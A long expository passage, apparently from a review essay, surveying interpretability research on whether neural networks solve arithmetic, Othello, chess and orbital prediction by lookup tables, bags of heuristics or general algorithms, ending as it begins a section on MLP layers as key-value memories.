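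They did receive indirect corrections, because their predictions for each row became the input for the next. Suppose part of a row is 0 1 1 1 0, with zeros on both sides. The next row should be 1 0 1 0 1. If the network gives 0 for the pattern 111, it predicts 1 0 0 0 1 instead, and nothing corrects the error. In the row after that, the three middle cells should be 0 1 0, but applying the XOR rule to the wrong row gives 1 0 1. The training program does check these three cells, because the true patterns that determine them are 101, 010 and 101. The network can remove all three errors by changing its answer for 111.

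With 50 passes through the data, this succeeded in only 8 of 80 runs, with ten runs for each possible missing entry. Gray counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cells right. All eight successes were for the patterns 010 and 101. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the six patterns that had failed before. All ten runs succeeded for each of four patterns, but only four of ten did for 111 and three of ten for 000. Accuracy on hidden cells stayed near zero until the networks got about 85% of visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Gray attributes this to the networks making too many other mistakes before that point for the indirect errors to stand out.

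Gray tested how multi-step training affected results on a different rule, which uses five cells and has 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. When the networks passed their predicted probabilities from one row to the next, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on hidden cells. When Gray rounded each prediction to 0 or 1 first, only one of ten succeeded and the average was 65.5%. Networks trained to predict a single row averaged 63.1%, about the same as always guessing the more common answer. On another three-cell rule, 16 of 80 runs with rounding still succeeded.

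This fits the information in the data. Gray used a program that solves systems of equations to check whether the visible cells determine the hidden ones. They always did with two predicted rows but never with one, so the paper's title overstates the result a little. The networks had direct evidence for seven of the eight entries and indirect evidence for the last. But they could not have used that evidence by blending the outputs of similar patterns. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got less than 1% of the hidden cells right after training on the visible cells from all four rows, though it had no way to pass corrections back through a series of its own predictions.

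Similarity does predict the missing pattern's output once the network has transformed the input. When Gray applied random forests to the activity after the transformer's layers, they gave the correct output for the missing pattern 94% to 100% of the time. As in the dispute about convex hulls, whether the missing case can be worked out from its neighbours depends on where you measure similarity, in the raw input or in the network's activity.

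The experiment is also consistent with a small lookup table, because a table with eight adjustable entries could receive the same indirect corrections and fill in the eighth entry. Gray's proof that one transformer layer can carry out any rule of this kind even uses eight neurons that each detect one pattern. Gray matched the outputs of two networks that had reached 100% accuracy to a formula that includes every combination of the three bits. This is weak evidence about how the networks work, because a formula with eight coefficients can match any table of eight entries. A neuron in the second layer of one network is more informative. It was active when the XOR was 1 and inactive when it was 0, so it responded to a property shared by four patterns rather than to a single pattern.

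A second experiment used a larger set of rules. Each problem contained five numbers from 0 to 63. The network had to work out which two operations, out of seven, turned the first three numbers into the fourth, then apply them with the fifth number in place of the third. One of the 49 ordered pairs never appeared in training. Averaged over all choices of the missing pair, the networks solved 41.8% of the problems that used it, compared with 4.3% for a kernel method and 0% for nearest neighbours.

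A program built from lookup tables did far better, scoring at least 99% on a selection of seven pairs of operations that were missing from the training problems. It estimated a table for each operation from those problems, then tried every pair of operations. Because each table covered a single operation, the program could combine them even in pairs that were absent from training.

All these networks were tiny and trained on noiseless data. Gray presents the results as proof that a transformer can learn to give correct answers where relying on similarity to the training inputs would give wrong ones, but not as evidence that large language models do so. Ordinary text also reflects many rules that it never states, but much less consistently than the rows of a cellular automaton do.

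## How does a language model add two numbers?

A general language model is trained on additions scattered through price lists, timetables and schoolbooks, mixed in with other text, rather than on a tidy table of sums. Even fairly small models still get most two-digit sums right. But they also have room to store all of those sums, so their accuracy doesn't show how they get the answers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two numbers. Single neurons in such models are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features, each active only occasionally, and mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because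 the replacement is imperfect, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Haiku itself.

### Two paths to 95

To find out what each feature does in addition, Lindsey and colleagues recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that, for 36 + 59, Haiku works out the answer's rough size and last digit separately.

The first path uses only approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, a feature for numbers that end in 9 feeds into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest to 92 is 95, so the answer is correct even though the rough estimate is off by 3.

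Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table" features, because they convert a property of the two inputs into a property of the sum. The network needs a middle step of this kind because a single feature cannot recognise every sum of 5 without also responding to other sums. A feature adds up one signal from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four signals as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first two totals pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, although neither of those sums is 5. The network therefore needs one step to recognise particular combinations of inputs and another to bring together the combinations that have the same sum.

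Haiku has thus memorised the addition table for single digits, as schoolchildren do, but it uses the rough estimate instead of carrying. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The features behind its answer of 95 were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. A model's own account of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses a lookup table.

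### One entry, many uses

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that were not arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest period had begun at minute 6, and the next number was 45, which is 6 + 39. Another was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

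When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the year it predicted for that reference changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. If Haiku had memorised the reference, retrieving the year would not have involved adding digits, so the replacement should not have changed the last digit to match the new sum.

The feature behaves like an entry in a lookup table, but it covers far more cases than a stored answer would, including 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums as well as years and minutes. Other parts of the network can also use its result. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 would normally push it to output 9, but other features respond to the type of expression and help make the 9 an input to the multiplication. Single-digit sums have the same role in school addition.

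The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't know how Haiku recognises that a journal reference calls for addition. But the features are probably not an artefact of the replacement layers, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition feature among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

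### A bag of heuristics

Earlier work on neurons had already suggested that language models add by combining partial clues. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models: Llama 3 in its 8B and 70B sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They located the relevant parts by activation patching. While a model works on "226 − 68 =", the researchers replace the activity of one part with the activity it had on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If that part matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. They scored each replacement as

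effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it.

A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers did most of the remaining computation. To check this circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages over many problems. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by comparing the correct answer's score with the highest score of any token. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer accurately only at the final position and only from about halfway through the layers onward.

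In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each of the four basic operations. Many of them followed simple patterns. One neuron was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the matching number tokens. Others responded to an even first number, a particular remainder, a digit pattern or two equal inputs. An automatic procedure classified 91% of the top neurons as heuristics of these types. That figure depends on categories the researchers had defined by eye, and on how close a match they required.

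No single heuristic determines the answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for even results would reduce them to 16, and a rule for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178. In the network, each rule adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit it rather than eliminating the others outright, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

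When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero. This was true at every stage of training they examined, beginning with the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. The heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, whereas in grokking a circuit replaces stored answers.

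Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Their experiments provide good evidence against memorisation, if that means storing whole answers. A bag of heuristics is a clear example of the stored-rule version of the lookup-table claim. Their case against robust algorithms is more debatable. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong, but they gave slightly less support to the correct answer. If the model failed because its rules were too narrow, fewer should have applied to those problems. The rules may therefore cover the whole range of problems but add up too imprecisely.

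The rules also don't depend on one notation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, and the overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions. The copied activity came from late layers and may already have contained the answer, so this result shows only that the formats share the final stage of the calculation.

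### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of all additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities describe most of what these models use to represent a number a in addition. One is a itself, and the other eight are

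cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T, called a period, places the number on a circle that repeats after T steps. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which numbers with the same last digit lie directly above one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock method that researchers found in small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

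| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

As in the small networks, the shorter periods help to separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100.

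To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and then restored its original representation inside the network. Restoring the full representation raised the score of the original answer by 8.3 points at the most effective layer. Restoring only a helix fitted to it raised the score by 7.2, and restoring a nine-term polynomial fit raised it by 3.1. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores for the number tokens.

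The important gap in this account is how the model combines the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. On some other tasks, such as whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what GPT-J used than a generic summary of the same size.

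### Rules or rotation?

The two accounts sound incompatible, since one rejects algorithms and the other describes one. Yet they may be describing the same neurons. Consider a neuron whose input follows a wave with period 10:

input = cos(360° × (sum − 5)/10)

The neuron's input is 1 if the sum ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for all other digits. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it detects sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a heuristic about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads from a circle. Similarly, a neuron that reads from the straight line or the circle with period 100 can act as a rule about ranges.

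Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fit both descriptions. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could in principle find the answer by moving six places around it.

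The evidence comes from moving activity between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues took the representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, activity from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated addition with 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the questions about months, this worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high. The model often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the interventions using questions it had got wrong, it had calculated the right sum and failed to convert it to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model makes that conversion. It might use a small lookup table.

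Most of the addition in one crucial layer depended on 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in that layer's MLP. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. The questions about months, weekdays and hours relied on subsets of almost exactly the same neurons, whereas a table of stored answers would need separate entries for "six months after August" and "6 + 8".

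The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group helps find the sum's position on the circle with that period. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as you would expect if the short periods sharpen the result.

The neurons also provide part of the missing middle step. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two signals. In one neuron with period 5, the first signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. This neuron acts much like a table entry for 0 + 1, comparable to Haiku's entry for 6 + 9. Its output is an arrow on the circle with period 5. The arrows from all the neurons in a group add up to one that points to the sum's position, so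 the group performs a rotation even though each neuron follows a narrow rule.

For addition, the two accounts seem to describe one mechanism at different levels of detail, though they do not match completely. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, such as those for digit patterns or a small set of division results, do not correspond to any simple circle. Feucht and colleagues also had to set the circular signals to ten times their normal strength to control the model's answers, so the model probably uses other information too.

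### Where the circles come from

A circular pattern does not necessarily mean that a network has learned to calculate. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and in those of much older systems that only assign vectors to words. The same periods appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

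The researchers therefore also tested whether a simple probe could read a number's remainder from its vector, scoring it from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. With a transformer of about 300 million parameters, the probe scored 96 for remainders after division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. With an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, it scored close to 0, although the LSTM's periodic pattern was stronger. The LSTM's vectors had a different average for each last digit, but they were so widely scattered that the groups overlapped.

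Whether the circles are usable depends on the context in which numbers appear in the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common it was, the periodic pattern remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers in one text with those from another, the score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. When each passage contained at most one number, it was 45. The model evidently learned from the words around each number and from other numbers nearby. The improvement was smooth throughout training, unlike in grokking.

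They also trained transformers only on addition, and found that how the text was split into tokens made a large difference. If each token holds three digits, adding nine-digit numbers requires the network to find sums modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. All the networks trained this way learned representations from which the probe could read remainders almost perfectly. If every number and every sum fits in a single token, the network doesn't have to work with remainders, and the representations varied from run to run. With one optimiser, one run grokked while another, differing only in its random seed, never learned to solve new sums.

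### What the mistakes reveal

A model's errors also provide evidence about its method. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it must compute the carry into a column before writing any digits to the right. The school method avoids this problem by starting from the right.

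Wen and colleagues argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1, and 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6 is the first digit of 651. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two:

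chance of an error = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The data were best fit by σ = 0.05. At this noise level, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error, while a potential of 1.97 leads to one about 27% of the time, usually because the model carries 2 instead of 1. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the observed error rate.

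The errors suggest that the model adds the digits in each column exactly but only estimates the carry from the right, much as Haiku combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum's size. If the model were using a table of stored sums, there would be no reason for its errors to cluster around carries. The school method wouldn't produce this pattern either, because a carry of 1 is equally certain in that method whether the potential is 1.51 or 1.97.

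Probes support this division. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column's total and another to read the carry. The total probe's output combined with the true carry gave the correct digit 96.0% of the time. The carry probe's output combined with the true total gave it 90.5% of the time, so the carry was the less reliable of the two. The model itself got 86.3% of digits right, and this rose to 89.6% when the researchers used both probes to find and replace inconsistent digits. The network's activity therefore sometimes contained the right answer when its output was wrong.

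Multiplication errors look different. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on 16,991 products without a calculator. The formula for carry errors fitted Qwen3.5-2B's results worse than a flat line did. The model's wrong answers were still close to the correct ones, with an average error of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one.

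A representation with several periods could produce these errors. A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine the digit. If the model keeps the parity but loses the remainder, and gets a 7 wrong, it will write 1, 3, 5 or 9 instead. Bolton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not examine the models' internal activity to confirm it. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which were much less accurate. Gemma and Qwen both split numbers into single digits, so tokenisation can't be the only reason for the difference.

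## Do models trained only on sequences represent what produced them?

Unlike an addition problem, which contains everything you need to solve it, most text describes something outside itself, such as a chess game or a journey. A network trained on the text receives only the description. It might learn just which words tend to follow which, or it might develop a world model, an internal representation of the system that the text describes. Board games are useful for testing whether a network has a world model because researchers can calculate the true position after every move.

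Othello is the game researchers have studied most. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times in a game of up to 60 moves.

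### Reading the board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens such as "E3", one for each square played, and the network had to predict the next token. The researchers did not give it the rules, the board or the fact that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

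The network could not have stored all the games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of the same network, gives its size as 25.3 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store less than a tenth of a bit for each of the 1.2 billion moves in the training data. Li and colleagues also tested memorisation directly by training another copy of the network without any games that began with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This copy's error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

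They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer of neurons was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, was wrong at least 20% of the time, so the more powerful probe might have been working out part of the board itself.

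Li and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black on E6. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. These errors averaged 0.12 per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in any legal game, so a table of stored games would have no entry for it. The intervention still reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

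In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that the linear probe failed because of its labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player who moves next. A black disc that stays on D3 is therefore "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. The activity that represents it reverses direction every turn, so a linear probe trained to detect "black" has no consistent signal to use.

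Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that, with the new labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. They could change a disc's owner just by adding a fixed vector to the activity at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as many as the original, more complicated intervention did. These results removed most of the doubt about the more powerful probe.

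The network does not always seem to need the full board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network was probably using both the board representation and simpler circuits.

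How a network is trained also affects how well it represents the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with a "myopic" version, which does not adjust the network's activity at one move to help with predictions at later moves. The myopic network represented the board much less accurately. This suggests that a network may represent a square that doesn't affect the next move because that square will matter later. But the myopic network also predicted moves less well, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

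Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%. Earlier training on ordinary language gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse.

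Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear transformation could match one model's activity to another's, rather than using a board probe. Without paired examples, the similarity after matching ranged from 73% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. However, two models can resemble each other without representing the board. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and when those games were random, they still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time. The study shows that many models can learn to predict legal moves, but the interventions on Othello-GPT are still the best evidence that the network represents the board.

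### How the network works out the board

Representing the state of a system is different from having a compact rule for updating it. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying transformers on variants of Othello, makes this distinction precise. It defines a game by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the new board after any move. The probes and interventions show that Othello-GPT represents the board. They don't show whether it computes the board by applying the flipping rule after each move, as a person would, or by combining many clues about who owns each disc.

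Work by Lin and colleagues in 2024 suggests that OthelloGPT combines clues. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found many neurons that follow explicit local rules. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, because the new disc may have captured the discs beside it. But if B4, C4 and D4 are all "mine" and the next square in the line is empty, the opponent has captured nothing there and the rule is wrong. Other parts of the network then have to outweigh it. The result resembles the bag of heuristics that researchers found in models doing arithmetic, and Lin and colleagues found no single short procedure behind it.

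A transformer may not be able to do much better. To apply the flipping rule move by move, it would need the board after move 19 before it could calculate the board after move 20. Information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so if the board after move 19 is complete in layer 5, the board after move 20 can be complete in layer 6 at the earliest. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full game would need about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to estimate the owners of all the discs from the whole list of moves in a few steps. Nobody has proved that local rules are the best way to do this, but it is not surprising that Othello-GPT doesn't work through the game move by move.

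Enough local rules can also amount to a general algorithm. A move in Othello is legal if, in at least one direction, one or more of the opponent's discs lie next to the empty square, followed by one of the player's own. A corner has three directions with up to six trapped discs in each, which makes 18 patterns. The 60 playable squares have 960 patterns in total. An ordinary program would generate these patterns with a short loop, while a transformer can check them all at once with separate neurons. A network with a detector for each pattern would find every legal move on every possible board, although each detector would apply only a local rule.

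Singh and colleagues measured how much of Othello-GPT fits this description. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from the board, the last move and the discs that move had flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the activity of well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing those neurons harmed its predictions much more.

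They also tested whether a neuron's rule described what the neuron did. For each square, they removed the neurons that detected one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move to H3 legal. They compared positions where the move was legal because of that pattern with positions where it was legal because of another pattern. For the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second.

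The tenfold difference is good evidence that these neurons detect specific patterns. But in about two thirds of the positions where the pattern was present, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise the pattern. More than half of the layer's neurons did not fit a short tree. Some may follow longer rules, and others may not follow local rules at all. Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their trees would not detect.

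### Looking ahead in chess

The chess network Leela receives the current board as input, so it has no hidden state to reconstruct. The question is instead whether it only recognises promising patterns or also looks ahead to future moves. The full Leela program searches through possible continuations, so *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) switched off this search and studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass.

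The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White wins by moving a knight to g6. A pawn has to take the knight, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Leela's transformer has a separate position for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look in the h4 position for information about the rook's move before the rook moved there.

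For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activity for one square from the altered puzzle into a run on the original. In the layer where this had the largest effect, copying the activity for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

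One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The researchers set only the attention share linking these two destinations to zero, out of the head's 4,096 shares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the other 4,095 shares together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

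A table that paired positions with good moves would not need to represent the third move. Leela might still have stored and retrieved common combinations of moves, but another experiment makes this less likely. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the lines along which a rook, bishop or knight can move. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from its future square. In 60% of these puzzles, the effect was again large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

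The evidence covers only one line of play in difficult puzzles that Leela got right. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a search program does, and they don't know the exact procedure it uses. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Leela may well choose moves in quieter positions by simpler rules.

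### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

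Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learns a new task from a little data. If it has learned to describe an orbit by masses, relative positions and velocities, it should make similar predictions for orbits in which these quantities are similar. They trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of examples, each with a different target calculated from these quantities. The copies often made different predictions for similar states, and often made similar predictions even when the states differed.

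They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, and it did so poorly. A program that searches for formulas then tried to describe the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which ignores distance altogether. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together separate heuristics for different data. The formulas themselves are weak evidence of what those heuristics are, because a formula search returns something even when the predictions are mostly error.

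The force was also hard to infer from the training data. In the main simulations, the planets did not pull on one another and the sun hardly moved, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this with another experiment, in which two bodies of similar mass orbited each other and the network saw two correct outputs for each orbit. The network still did poorly, and the formula search again returned the wrong law.

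The same researchers applied their test to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board would give all of those orders the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for consistency on identical boards, about the same as an untrained one. It was worse than the untrained network at telling different boards apart, partly because it tended to group boards with the same legal moves.

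This is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of the linear probe because the two methods measure different things. A probe can find the board anywhere in the network's activity, and the interventions show that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves. Training on a new task draws on whatever information makes the new answers easiest to fit, which may be the legal moves in a network trained to predict them. A network can therefore represent a state and use it for one purpose without readily using it for another.

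In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. In its internal map, the points of a circular orbit formed blurred clusters, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

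Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits, using the coordinates themselves as inputs and adding some noise during training to stop errors from building up. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | Variation in the force explained by a probe | Variation in the ellipse explained by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
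| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Given two positions, the network has to calculate how the planet's motion is changing, so the force is useful. Given a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow it, which gave more accurate predictions over long periods. All the orbits had the same central mass, so the experiment could not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. The experiment also relied on probes and included no interventions to confirm that the networks used what the probes found.

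A study of simpler physical systems did include interventions. According to a summary from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, a transformer trained on oscillators, such as weights on springs, internally computed a matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate such a system's next state from its current one. The network therefore seems to have learned a compact update rule as well as the state.

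An ellipse takes only a few numbers to describe, and the ellipse method works for orbits that were not in the training data, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they describe it as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". But the method covers only one kind of motion. If two planets passed close enough to pull each other off course, the ellipses would give the wrong answer, while Newton's law would still apply.

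## Are facts stored as entries in a table?

A network can't work out from the name "Australia" that the capital is Canberra. Facts like this follow no rule, unlike sums and orbits, so a model that gives the right answer must have stored it in some form. The lookup-table view should therefore be most accurate for facts. Researchers can also read the equation for an MLP layer as describing a lookup table, which suggests where such a table might be.

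### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on a trained model. Leaving out some constants, an MLP layer computes

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

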